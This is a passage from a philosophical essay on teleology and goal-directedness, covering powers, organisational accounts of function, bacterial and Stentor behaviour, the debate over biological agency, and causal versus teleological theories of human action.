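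The other requirement, which Yates finds more interesting, is that consciousness shouldn't be a coincidence. Suppose we have a biological explanation of how our brains evolved and a separate theory of which brains are conscious. Together they imply that we are conscious. But if consciousness is irreducible, the history of our brains is unrelated to the principles that make them conscious, so it seems to be luck that evolution produced brains of the right kind. A law that favoured such brains because they are conscious would remove the coincidence.

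Yates answers that science allows plenty of coincidences, and that Nagel himself accepts most of them. Nagel objects to this one because consciousness is remarkable, but whether something is remarkable may depend on our attitude to it. This reply is strong because even if Nagel said that consciousness matters whatever anyone thinks of it, he would still have to explain why things that matter are less likely to be coincidences.

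Asma complains in *Teleology Rises from the Grave* that the dispute over Nagel's book has revived an old misunderstanding of Kant. Kant's rule for studying organisms gives Nagel little support, because a biologist can ask what a kidney is for without supposing that any law made kidneys more likely.

### Fragility and breaking

Other philosophers look for ends in the properties of things. A vase is fragile even if it never breaks. Its fragility is a disposition, or *power*, to break when struck, and breaking is the power's *manifestation*. Kroll (2017) argues in *Teleological Dispositions* that a power is directed at its manifestation whether or not the manifestation ever occurs. As Tugby explains the theory, to be disposed to do something in certain circumstances is just to be in a state directed at doing it in those circumstances. When the circumstances arise, the thing either does it at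 once or begins a process that would lead to its doing it if uninterrupted. For example, salt dropped into water starts to dissolve, even if someone takes it out before it has fully dissolved.

George Molnar had earlier compared this directedness to the way thoughts are about things and concluded that even electrons have a physical kind of intentionality. Tugby disagrees, because someone can think about a thing without tending to bring it about, and it is hard to see how an electron could represent anything. He prefers to treat the directedness of powers as basic, much as Aristotle, on Gotthelf's reading, treats an embryo's potential for its adult form.

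Tugby then uses powers to explain goals, taking a system's goal to be whatever its characteristic persistent and plastic powers are directed at. The salmon whose stream has dried up still has the power to swim home, but the drought interrupts the process that this power began. Powers also make it true that an animal would reach its goal in better conditions, and Tugby found nothing in Ernest Nagel's theory that does this.

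But an animal has many powers, and the theory has to say which of them gives it its goal. Tugby considers a doctor who is physically able both to heal and to murder. He answers that in an immediate sense she has only the power to heal, because she is benevolent. That seems right, but it explains her goal by what she wants. His example of a crying baby has the same difficulty. If milk is the goal only because the baby wants it, then the theory still relies on wanting in the cases where people most disagree about whether goals need a mind.

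### Whether every power has a goal

Tugby distinguishes ends from goals. He holds that all powers have ends, including an electron's power to repel other electrons, but that only the persistent and plastic powers of complex systems have goals. This lets him deny that a vase has the goal of breaking. He admits that persistence and plasticity come in degrees and that he can't say exactly where goals begin, though he is inclined to set the standard low.

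Kodaj thinks that even "end" is too strong a word for what the electron has. It doesn't repel other electrons for the sake of anything, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. Unlike a salmon that never gets home, a vase that never breaks hasn't failed at anything. Tugby could reply that only something with a goal can fail. But then persistence and plasticity separate the salmon from the vase, and Ernest Nagel had already used those properties without assuming that powers have ends. Tugby adds an account of what a goal-directed process is directed at when it never reaches its goal.

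David Armstrong objected that, on that account, an unbroken vase would have to point to a breaking that doesn't exist. Tugby answers, following Plato, that breaking exists as an abstract type, and would exist even if nothing ever broke. So the salmon's power is directed at a type, getting home, and not at an arrival that never happens. This doesn't explain why the vase's fragility is directed at breaking and not at melting, since both types exist. Tugby has to treat that as a basic fact about fragility.

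If he is right, premise 2 is false, because a power exists now and can affect what happens without representing anything. But some goals may be beyond any power. Tugby discusses a man who wants to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, and suggests that his behaviour could be directed at an abstract type that nothing in our world can have. He is much less sure about someone trying to prove a false mathematical conjecture, because a proof is logically impossible and there may be no such type. He allows that this kind of goal may need directedness that doesn't come from powers, and one option he considers is that it comes from the person's intention.

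## Organisms as agents without minds

If having a power is enough to have an end, as Tugby thinks, then even an electron has ends. Hans Jonas thought that having a purpose requires much more. In an essay on cybernetics included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a device with feedback can carry out a purpose but can't have one, because nothing is at stake for it.

### What a torpedo has to lose

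Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow counted a homing torpedo's behaviour as purposeful, but Jonas thought the purpose belonged to the people who fired it. The torpedo gains nothing by hitting the ship and is destroyed when it does, whereas a fox that keeps failing to catch anything starves.

Jonas traced the difference between organisms and machines to metabolism. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an organism has to keep replacing its own material, and it dies if it stops. Bacterial spores complicate this claim, since they can survive for years with almost no metabolism. But a spore can't grow or reproduce without restarting its metabolism, so it still depends on a process it must carry out itself.

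Part of Jonas's objection is about what separates a system from its surroundings. An electrician may count the boiler as part of the thermostat or not, and the metal strip works the same way in either case. A bacterium makes the membrane that separates it from the water, so its boundary doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

The objection also concerns where a system's standards come from. A room at 15 degrees is too cold for the householder, not for the thermostat, whereas too little food is bad for the bacterium itself, because it will die without more. So "good for", the phrase on which Bedau's account of value relied, has a sense that doesn't involve wanting anything.

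Jonas's argument counts against attributing purposes to torpedoes and thermostats as people now build them. It doesn't rule out purposes in all artefacts, since a manufactured thing might also have to build and repair itself to survive. Nguyen's Eve, the imagined first synthetic cell, would have its survival at stake as much as any bacterium does.

Jonas also believed that even the simplest organisms have some kind of inner life and are concerned about their own existence. If that is what it means for an organism to have something at stake, then purposes need at least a rudimentary mind. The organisational account of function keeps the idea that living things depend on their own activity, but does not require them to be concerned about their existence.

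### How a heart helps to maintain itself

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an organisational account in 2009. They start with systems that last only while energy and matter flow through them, such as a candle flame. The flame's heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour keeps the flame hot. But a flame has no separate parts that do different jobs, so on their account it has no functions.

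An animal's body does have such parts. The heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen and food to cells throughout the body. Those cells keep the body alive, and the body supplies the heart's own muscle with blood and replaces its worn-out proteins. By pumping, the heart therefore helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. The account turns this loop into a definition:

$$T \text{ has a function in system } S \iff \begin{cases} T \text{ helps to maintain the organisation of } S, \\ \text{the organisation of } S \text{ produces and maintains } T, \text{ and} \\ \text{different parts of } S \text{ contribute in different ways.} \end{cases}$$

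The function of $T$ is whatever it contributes to maintaining the body. The heart's thumping contributes nothing, so it isn't a function. The body feeds a tumour, but the tumour doesn't help to maintain the body, so it has no function. A pacemaker does help, but a factory made it and the body can't repair it, so it has only the extrinsic purpose its makers gave it.

Later versions of the account use the concept of a *constraint*, which directs a process without being used up while the process runs. The heart's valves make blood flow one way, and a single beat leaves them almost unchanged, though they would eventually wear out if the body didn't maintain them. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes an organism as a network of constraints that together produce and maintain one another, which supporters of the account call closure. Closure resembles Kant's second condition on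 a natural purpose.

Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in 2017 that closure makes an organism's activity teleological. An organism's activity helps to explain why it exists, so they take its continued existence to be the goal of that activity and the standard by which it goes well or badly. *Naturalizing relevance realization* calls an organism "its own final cause" and says that its organisation at one time presupposes its later states. This needn't mean that later states act on earlier ones, because the explanation can run forward in time, as when this morning's heartbeats help to explain why there is a living heart this afternoon.

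Some traits don't maintain the animal that has them. Sperm do nothing to keep a man alive, and a mother's milk feeds her child, not her. Supporters of the organisational account reply that parents and offspring belong to one organisation that continues across generations. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that this turns the theory into an etiological account like Wright's. A man produces sperm because his father's sperm helped to produce him, and that is the kind of history Millikan already appeals to. They concluded that the organisational account has no real advantage over the etiological one.

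The charge is fair about sperm and partly fair about the heart, which is there this afternoon because it pumped this morning. But this history need not include selection, since a heart would meet the three conditions even if no animal had ever had a worse one. The history can also be very short, because Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as his body began to maintain it. If the account is etiological, it is closer to what Buller calls the weak version than to Millikan's.

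### A bacterium's runs and tumbles

A heart has a function, but if anything has the goal of staying alive, it is the whole animal. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) suggest testing whether something is a candidate for having goals by considering whether it could maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell could. A heart couldn't unless a surgeon reconnected it, and a human gene couldn't copy itself without the machinery around it. A honeybee colony passes, since beekeepers move whole hives. So do some stretches of DNA that encode the enzymes that copy them around the cell. Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that the answer depends on which environment counts as normal, and that no general rule settles this.

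Barandiaran and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a minimal agent must have a boundary, activity and a norm of its own. The swimming of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* illustrates these requirements.

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, leaving it facing a new, largely random direction. As it swims, the cell compares the current concentration of a chemical, such as an amino acid, with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell is less likely to tumble, so runs in that direction last longer.

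Suppose that a cell can move only towards food or away from it, at 20 micrometres per second. Its runs last 1.4 seconds on average towards the food and 1 second away from it. Each tumble takes 0.1 seconds and leaves both directions equally likely. Its average speed towards the food is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(20 \times 1.4) - \tfrac{1}{2}(20 \times 1)}{\tfrac{1}{2}(1.4 + 1) + 0.1} = \frac{4}{1.3} \approx 3.1 \text{ micrometres per second.}$$

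The cell reaches the food by delaying tumbling while the food concentration is rising. It does not aim at the food, and nothing in it needs to represent where the food is.

The bacterium easily meets the boundary and activity conditions, but it less obviously meets the norm condition. Swimming brings the cell food it needs to survive, so the swimming can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the cell's own metabolism.

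Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use, and isn't attracted by some that it uses readily. We can call these mistakes, which are possible only if the bacterium has a standard. However, the standard doesn't control the swimming, because the cell responds to what its receptors detect and not to how well it is doing. *Azospirillum brasilense* is a clearer example of an organism that regulates itself by its own standard, because this bacterium steers mainly by changes in its own energy level.

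It isn't always clear which system a norm belongs to. Fulda points out that a neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, chases bacteria much as an amoeba chases its prey. But the amoeba is feeding itself, while the neutrophil is protecting the body. By the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, the agent in the neutrophil's case seems to be the animal, not the cell.

### Goals that explain without causing

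Fulda thinks the organisational account shows how agents can be part of the physical world but leaves their goals with nothing to explain, because a description of how a cell's parts maintain one another already seems complete. He therefore turns to Denis Walsh's ecological view, according to which goals explain behaviour without causing it.

Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. When the gazelle jumps left, the cheetah turns left, and if the gazelle had jumped right, the cheetah would have turned right. In general, if a system does $M$ in order to reach a goal $G$, then, other things being equal:

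- if $G$ had required some other action $M^*$, the system would have done $M^*$;
- if the system had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

An investigator can test the first conditional by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same. Fulda compares the link between goal and means to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, in which a goal requires its means, as when a saw must be made of iron if it is to cut. The cheetah's left turn therefore has both a causal explanation, that its nerves and muscles produced the turn, and a teleological one, that catching the gazelle required it at that moment.

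On this view, premise 2 of the argument for an agent is ambiguous, because a result might make a difference by causing something or by explaining it. Fulda can agree that a future catch doesn't cause anything now, but deny that the catch must be represented to explain what the cheetah does.

Fulda's view is close to Charles Taylor's law, and the fox that walks past a rabbit it can't smell is a problem for both. Fulda could say that other things aren't equal when the fox has no scent to follow. But to know when this exception applies, we have to know what the fox can detect, and that is a fact about the causes of its behaviour.

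The conditionals are also true of a thermostat. If the room had needed more heat, the heating would have run longer. Fulda answers that a thermostat's goal comes from its designer, while an agent's goals are its own. That may be right, but we can't tell from the pattern of behaviour alone.

Fulda combines the two accounts. The ecological view describes a pattern that very different systems can share, from amoebas to cheetahs, and closure explains how a physical system can produce it. The combination works better than either account alone because closure helps show that the goal belongs to the cheetah, while the conditionals help show that the goal is this particular gazelle.

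### One cell with several ways to escape

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism. It anchors its narrow end to debris and draws food into its mouth by beating the cilia, or tiny hairs, at its wide end. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when it was repeatedly irritated, it bent away, changed the beating of its cilia, contracted onto its anchor and finally let go and swam off. Two researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967, but they had used a related species that tends to swim freely.

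Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, tried again with the right species. Jennings's red powder rarely had any effect, so they used a fine needle to release pulses of plastic beads in a weak solution of sodium azide, which is toxic to cells. They made 57 video recordings. Few cells showed the whole series in order, but all 44 they counted as letting go had contracted first, and 30 had also bent away or changed their cilia. In 40 of 44 cases, bending or a change in the cilia came before the first contraction, compared with about 22 expected if the order were random.

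Dexter and colleagues also counted how many contractions each cell made before it let go. If a cell has the same chance $p$ of letting go after every contraction, the proportion still attached after $k$ contractions is $(1-p)^k$. Their results fitted this pattern closely, with

$$(1-p)^k = e^{-0.689k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - e^{-0.689} \approx 0.50.$$

About half of these cells therefore let go after each contraction, as if at random, so only about one in eight would still be attached after three.

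Dexter and colleagues call this decision-making because a cell changes its response when it receives similar stimulation again. The results are good evidence that a single cell without nerves has several ways to escape, and that it usually tries others before leaving its feeding place. But the stimulation may not have stayed the same, since azide could have built up around the cell. The experimenters also gave each pulse when the cell seemed to have settled down, rather than after a fixed period of undisturbed observation. The coin-toss pattern suggests that the cell doesn't keep count of its contractions. A fairly simple random switch could produce that part of the behaviour, and some biologists would say that calling it a decision adds nothing to the explanation.

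### The case against biological agency

In *Biological agency* (2025), published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise the view that all organisms are capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. One of their main targets is a 2022 article in which Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh argued that agency fills gaps left by theories that focus on genes.

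DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a few animals with complex brains represent goals. In all other organisms, they think, goal-directedness is simply adaptation by natural selection. Persistence and plasticity can't show otherwise, because animals and plants also tend towards death from many starting points and by many routes, and death isn't their goal. We also can't identify an organism's goals by what seems good for it. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they damage their livers and guts and die soon afterwards, while males kept away from females live longer. We can tell that the behaviour is adaptive only by checking whether these males leave more offspring.

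The marsupials are a serious problem for any account that makes survival the standard of an organism's activity. A supporter of the organisational account can include the offspring in the self-maintaining system, but that move led Artiga and Martínez to say that the account is etiological.

DiFrisco and Gawne also deny that agency offers a different kind of explanation from mechanism. Defenders of agency point out that whole organisms influence their parts, but mechanistic explanations can include such influence. Biologists explain mechanically how the voltage across a nerve cell controls channels in its membrane and how the channels in turn affect the voltage. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't explain how the wound heals or why healing sometimes fails.

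Finally, they think claims about self-determination are untestable. No experiment can change a whole organism while leaving all its parts as they were, so none can show that the whole rather than some part was the cause. Describing a cell as choosing doesn't help either. When glucose runs low, *E. coli* can switch to digesting lactose, because two regulators turn on the necessary genes. Some heated liquids also switch between stable patterns of flow, so if switching is choosing, the liquids choose too. The organisational account can exclude the liquids, since their patterns of flow have no specialised parts that produce and repair one another. But this distinguishes organisms by how they are built rather than by whether they choose.

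Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses the critics of a category error. He thinks agency is something for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis, and not a rival to natural selection. Knowing that selection gave animals appetites doesn't tell us how hunger works. Likewise, selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, which depends on factors such as how hungry the fox is and whether it has young to look after. Sultan gives a similar reply in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), saying that agency is a physical result of natural processes and involves no conscious desire.

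Ball is right that we can ask how a capacity works as well as how it evolved. But he agrees that mechanisms explain how it works, so he isn't defending the view that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, though he acknowledges that some people hold it. The remaining question is whether "agency" names a single phenomenon worth studying. One reason for some caution is that Ball describes a virus pursuing a bacterium, when viruses of this kind can't swim and mostly reach bacteria by drifting into them. The neutrophil is a much better case of pursuit.

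In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) defend the broader claim that there is no life without agency and that even basic life processes are a form of it. If so, calling a bacterium an agent in this basic sense adds little to calling it alive. They also describe further levels of agency, which could be more informative if biologists found ways to measure them. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody yet has a theory of agency that could guide such research.

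### Having a goal and seeming to have one

Okasha told Quanta Magazine that we should distinguish the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they act as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond flexibly, which biologists have always recognised. But treating an animal as if it had a goal can help a biologist work out why a trait evolved, even if the animal has no goal.

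Bourrat and Barron similarly separate the two questions. A thing's ability to maintain itself bears on whether it could have a goal, but not on whether it is useful to describe it as having one. A gene fails their test, yet a biologist may find it helpful to ask what would benefit the gene. Such descriptions can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest what to look for, though they may omit important details. A successful description in terms of goals is therefore weak evidence that the goals are real.

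Okasha also doubts that the processes people call goal-directed have much in common. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream by different means. He thinks goal-directedness is a real feature of nature only if these processes share something internal, and the best candidate he finds is a representation of the goal. Closure is another candidate, since all three animals consist of parts that maintain one another. But closure is a property of the whole organism, so we can't tell from closure alone what any one process is aimed at.

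### Goals that depend on an agent without a mind

If nobody wanted a warm room, 20 degrees would not be a thermostat's goal, only the temperature at which it switches the heating off. A bacterium would need food even if nobody had ever designed it or thought about it. On the organisational account, the bacterium's goal still depends on an agent, namely the bacterium itself, because the goal would not exist without a system that has to keep itself in existence. The bacterium can be this agent without having beliefs or desires.

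A minimal agent is by definition something that acts by its own norms, but we can identify a bacterium's norms without already knowing its goals. A biochemist can discover which of the cell's parts maintain one another, and what the cell needs to keep them going, without mentioning goals. Calling the bacterium a minimal agent is therefore not just a trick of definition.

On this account, premise 2 of the argument for an agent is false. The bacterium's chemistry records recent concentrations, which someone might call a representation of the past, but nothing in the cell has to represent the food it has yet to reach. Like Frankfurt's spider, the bacterium can move towards something without thinking about it.

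DiFrisco and Gawne would trace the bacterium's goal to selection among its ancestors, so on their view the goal doesn't need even a minimal agent as its source. The organisational and selection accounts usually imply the same goal for ordinary bacteria, but they would differ about Nguyen's Eve. If she swam towards food and lived on what she found, then on the organisational account, but not the selection account, she would have a goal of her own from her first day.

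## Intention, desire and human action

If the organisational account is right, a bacterium can have a goal without wanting anything. The woman who walks every evening for her health wants to be healthy, and nobody doubts that she is an agent with a goal. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts explains the others. Health may be her goal because she wants it, or wanting something may be only one way of having it as a goal, and bacteria may have goals in another way.

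### Goals as objects of desire

Woodfield (1976) tried to give a single account of the purposes, goals and functions that we attribute to people, animals and machines. He based it on wanting. A woman's goal in walking, for example, is whatever she wants the walking to achieve. His broader concept of a goal covers only processes driven by something like wanting. Lowell Nissen made a similar argument in 1997.

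This mentalist analysis makes sense of goals that are never reached, including impossible ones. An inventor may spend years on a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. Nothing he does tends to produce one, and the results of his work don't reveal his goal. His goal is still clear because he wants to build one and believes that a different arrangement of weights will do it.

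Theories that define goals by behaviour have much more trouble explaining goal-directed action than mentalist theories do. Tugby reports Nissen's complaint that Braithwaite's theory depends on trial and success. A mentalist can say that Scheffler's dog wanted to get out of the cave and would have changed its mind in the cold. A mentalist can just as easily explain a counterexample to Wright's formula, the man who wears a copper bracelet for his arthritis, by saying that he wants a cure and believes the bracelet is one.

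These cases show that some goals need something like a desire, but not that all do. A thermostat can also fall short of its set temperature, and we can explain what it was regulating by how its parts are connected, without attributing a desire to it.

The main objection to mentalism is that it turns much of biology into metaphor. Ernest Nagel pointed out that biologists attribute goals to organisms that can't have beliefs or intentions, and even to parts of organisms. To fit a tadpole's growth into Woodfield's broader concept, we would have to find something in its genetic material that resembles a desire to be a frog. Okasha agrees with Nagel that growth isn't much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. But he thinks Woodfield may be right that biologists who talk about goals are, to some extent, treating organisms like people.

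A mentalist can accept that talk of goals in biology is figurative, but must then say what literal fact it conveys. Suppose the fact is that tadpoles become frogs despite injuries and changes in temperature. Many other living processes correct themselves in similar ways, so biologists have found something real, and it is hard to see what difference it would make to refuse to call it goal-directedness.

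The word "want" is also a problem. A conscript may dig a trench without any wish to see it dug. A mentalist can reasonably answer that the conscript wants the trench as a means of avoiding punishment, but this uses "want" in a thin sense. If wanting the trench only means having it as a goal, Woodfield's analysis doesn't explain what a goal is.

### Davidson's challenge

Even if the woman's goal is what she wants, we can still ask how her wanting it explains her walk. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that a person's reasons could cause her actions. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that they do.

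Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, illustrates the theory with Bob, who does a headstand to impress Sally. Bob has what Davidson calls a pro attitude towards impressing Sally, a broad term that covers desires and anything else that counts in favour of an action for him. He also believes that a headstand will impress her. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together Bob's *primary reason*. On this theory, with "wants" standing for any pro attitude,

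$$A \text{ does } B \text{ in order to achieve } G \iff \begin{cases} A \text{ wants } G, \\ A \text{ believes that doing } B \text{ will promote } G, \text{ and} \\ \text{the desire and belief cause } A \text{ to do } B \text{ in the right way.} \end{cases}$$

Davidson included causation because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Alfred Mele gives the example of Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn one morning. The time suits his schedule, and he wants to get back at a neighbour who recently woke him at dawn with her mower. Suppose he mows the lawn for only one of these reasons. Davidson challenges anyone who denies that reasons are causes to say what makes it true that Al acted on that reason and not the other.

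Davidson's answer is that Al acted on the reason that caused him to mow. Davidson held that strict causal laws involve only physical properties, so Al's desire can cause his mowing only because it is also some physical event in his brain. We could know this without knowing which event it is, so Löhrer concludes that the theory guarantees a physical cause without picking out the reason on which Al acted. A causalist can fairly reply that Davidson asked what makes one explanation true, not how we find out which explanation is true.

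A more serious difficulty concerns what Al's desires are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The pitch and loudness of the notes break the glass, and would have done so whatever the words meant. If Al's brain likewise moves his body only because of its physical properties, it's unclear why it matters that one of his brain states is a desire for *revenge*. But Al's two reasons differ in what they are about. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has a very good theory of how the content of a desire helps to produce behaviour.

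### The climber's grip

Davidson's theory includes the words "in the right way" because of cases like the following. In his example, a climber holding another on a rope wants to be rid of him and believes she could do it by loosening her grip. The thought unnerves her so much that her hand opens. Her desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they gave her reason to make, but she didn't drop him intentionally. Philosophers call such a sequence a *deviant causal chain*.

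A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Davidson, Betty shoots at Jughead, meaning to kill him, and misses badly. The bullet knocks down a branch, releasing a swarm of hornets that sting him to death. Betty fired intentionally, but it is doubtful that she killed him intentionally.

Davidson came to think that nobody could spell out the right kind of causation, and that his theory didn't need anyone to. Other causalists have tried. Mele imagines agents with an implant that lets a command through to their muscles if it comes directly from an intention, and blocks it if it comes from nervousness. With this implant, the climber's hand would have stayed closed. Löhrer objects that this excludes too much, because people in competitions and exams sometimes do their best only because their intention to do well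 makes them nervous.

The nervous athlete, however, continues to control the movements that her nerves affect, whereas the climber's hand would have opened even if she had changed her mind a moment earlier. This suggests that a desire causes a movement in the right way only if the agent can keep adjusting the movement to suit what she wants.

An intention can guide a movement that the person doesn't make directly. For example, a woman can use her right hand to push her paralysed left arm along a path she has chosen. Her intention guides both arms, but she directly moves only the right one. A causalist therefore also has to explain direct control, which looks very much like the self-correction that Braithwaite and Nagel used to define goals. If so, the causal theory of action relies on a kind of goal-directedness that it doesn't explain.

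### Purpose as a basic form of explanation

George Wilson and Scott Sehon conclude that purposes don't reduce to causes. Wilson (1989) argues that when we give the intention with which someone acted, we are saying that she directed the action at some result. If we say that the woman walks because she wants to be healthy, we mention her desire to indicate the result at which she directs her walk, not to name its cause. In *Teleological Realism*, Sehon (2005) argues that everyday explanations of behaviour don't compete with those of physical science because they answer a different question.

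Michael Thompson, another critic of the causal theory, gives an example of how something could explain an action without causing it. Someone says, "I am breaking an egg because I'm making an omelette." Making the omelette doesn't cause the breaking of the egg, because breaking the egg is part of making the omelette. The explanation works by placing a small action within a larger one that is still under way.

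Sehon thinks that two principles guide us when we look for a purpose:

- Agents act in ways that suit their goals, given their circumstances and what they believe.
- Agents have goals that are of value, given those same circumstances and beliefs.

We therefore look for the goal that makes the best sense of an action, given everything else we know about the person. Löhrer describes how this can stop us from finding a purpose where there is none. For example, Sally presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that is due immediately. Pressing the key is an excellent way to delete the paper, but people who know Sally know that she cares about it and isn't rash. They can make much better sense of her action by supposing she thought the key would save the file.

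Sehon answers Davidson's challenge by asking what the person would have done in other circumstances. If Al mowed his lawn to get revenge on his neighbour, then, other things being equal, he would have put it off if the neighbour had been away. If he mowed only because it fit his schedule, he would have done it even with the neighbour away, but not on a morning when he was busy.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows why this test can fail. Joe turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out, that suggests he wanted to scare the cat, but it doesn't prove it. He may have done it to annoy his wife, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out. Al could likewise have a second reason that he would act on only if the first were absent.

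Sehon thinks that facts about what people would have done depend on a more basic fact, that Joe directed his behaviour at one goal and not the other. He doesn't claim that the facts about what people would have done make an explanation by purpose true. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate, since one side appeals to a causal fact and the other to a fact about purpose. He adds that causalists can't observe the causal chain in Al's brain, so in practice they have to interpret Al's behaviour just as Sehon does.

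But the causalist has a small advantage when someone has two reasons to act and either would have been enough. If two wires run to an alarm and either could have set it off, an electrician can still find out which one carried the current. In principle, a scientist could do the same for Al's two reasons, provided that each corresponds to something identifiable in his brain. Sehon denies that we should expect this, and nobody has shown that he is wrong. If he is right, though, once we know everything Al would have done in other circumstances, there may be nothing further to examine to find out which reason he acted on.

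### Norm and the Martians

Mele devised a different test for Sehon's view. Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, discover his intention, paralyse his body and use electrical jolts to move it up the ladder. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control. Norm's movements fit his plans perfectly, so Sehon's account seems to imply that he is climbing in order to get his hat. But Norm doesn't seem to be climbing at all, because the Martians are moving him.

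Sehon replies that Norm is acting. He argues that if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger, we would hold Norm responsible. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that we would hold him responsible for the shot only if we already thought he had fired it. We might also blame him just for intending to kill.

Sehon's other reply is more persuasive. In it, doctors put a device in Jane's paralysed finger and another in her brain. When Jane is about to move the finger, a computer detects this and makes the finger move as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The reviewer objects that when a computer moves a person's body in response to her intentions, the computer is doing the moving. But nerves also carry signals from one part of the body to another, and it's hard to see why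 replacing them with wires should stop Jane from moving her finger.

Jane's case seems clear because her device reliably puts her finger under the control of her intentions, whereas the Martians carry out Norm's intention only for as long as they choose to. This difference is causal, which is a problem for Sehon, who holds that the causal history of a movement is irrelevant to whether it is an action.

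Two variations make the problem worse. Suppose first that the Martians move Norm before he has thought of climbing the ladder. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting, because he would be baffled to find himself on the ladder, which doesn't fit with his having the goal of climbing it. Now suppose that Norm already wants to climb the ladder but hasn't decided to, since he also wants to clean the garage. The reviewer thinks Sehon would have to count Norm as acting here. Yet the Martians do the same thing to his body in both cases, and it seems odd that a desire he hasn't decided to act on could make the second an action.

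### Why explaining people works

Sehon says that people reliably act in ways that suit their goals, and that this is a "brute, irreducible fact" with no further explanation. Worley, in *Teleological Realism*, a review that shares its title with Sehon's book, finds this unsatisfying. She compares people with a chess program that may try to control the centre of the board early in each game. We can discover this goal by asking what makes the best sense of the program's moves, but we can also explain why this way of finding its goals works. Programmers designed it to win, and a detailed account of its structure would show how it selects its moves.

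Worley thinks there must be a comparable explanation for people, because otherwise it would be an enormous coincidence that brains, which are complicated physical structures, so reliably produce behaviour that makes sense. She accepts that such an explanation might not reduce purposes to causes, since showing why a method succeeds doesn't replace it.

Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, denies that there is any mystery in explaining actions by reasons. He argues that a person who can act intentionally must also be able to give and understand reasons, so these explanations don't need support from physical science. That may explain why people who exchange reasons understand one another, but not how a brain becomes able to take part in such exchanges. Evolution and learning are surely part of the answer, because an animal whose movements didn't suit its needs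 would soon die. Sehon could strengthen his position by accepting all this, and he could still claim that purposes are irreducible.

### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a useful way to distinguish the actions of persons. She said that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. A woman asked why she is walking can answer, "For my health." If someone asks why she is wearing out her shoes, she may say that she hadn't realised she was, and then the question doesn't apply. It still applies if she says, "No particular reason." Anscombe compared this to asking how much money someone has in his pocket, which is a sensible question even if the answer is "None."

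The reason for an action need not be a goal. In Stoutland's example, he waves at a friend across the street because the friend waved at him, not in order to bring anything about. He adds that describing the movement as a wave already includes his intention. The intention is therefore part of what he did, while his friend's earlier wave explains why he did it. If Stoutland is right, Sehon is wrong to treat explanation by a further goal as the model for all explanations of action.

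Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler account by Sarah Paul, in which people know what they intend and infer from this what they are doing. On either account, people can state their reasons and reconsider them when someone objects.

Frankfurt's spider can't do any of this, but its movements across the table have an aim. He contrasted it with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may move in much the same pattern, but the second spider isn't moving itself. The contrast doesn't depend on what either spider thinks about its reasons, so guided movement requires much less than personal agency.

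People also make goal-directed movements without noticing them. A woman's fingers may work a sweet wrapper loose from her hand while she is thinking about something else. If someone asked her why she was doing it, she might say that she hadn't noticed. Anscombe's question "Why?" therefore separates what a person does for a reason she could give from what she does without one. If the woman's movements have a goal but she has no reason she could give for them, then even in human beings a goal doesn't require the exercise of personal agency.

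A mentalist can say that the woman wanted to be rid of the wrapper without being aware of it, and that the spider wants, in some simple way, to cross the table. This reply keeps the link between goals and desire, but only by allowing desires that require very little mental capacity.

### The circle between agents and goals

Explaining goals by agents becomes circular if we have already explained agents by goals. Sehon, for example, equates intentional actions with goal-directed ones. Someone who accepts this can't go on to define goal-directed behaviour as what an agent does when she acts, because each definition would rely on the other:

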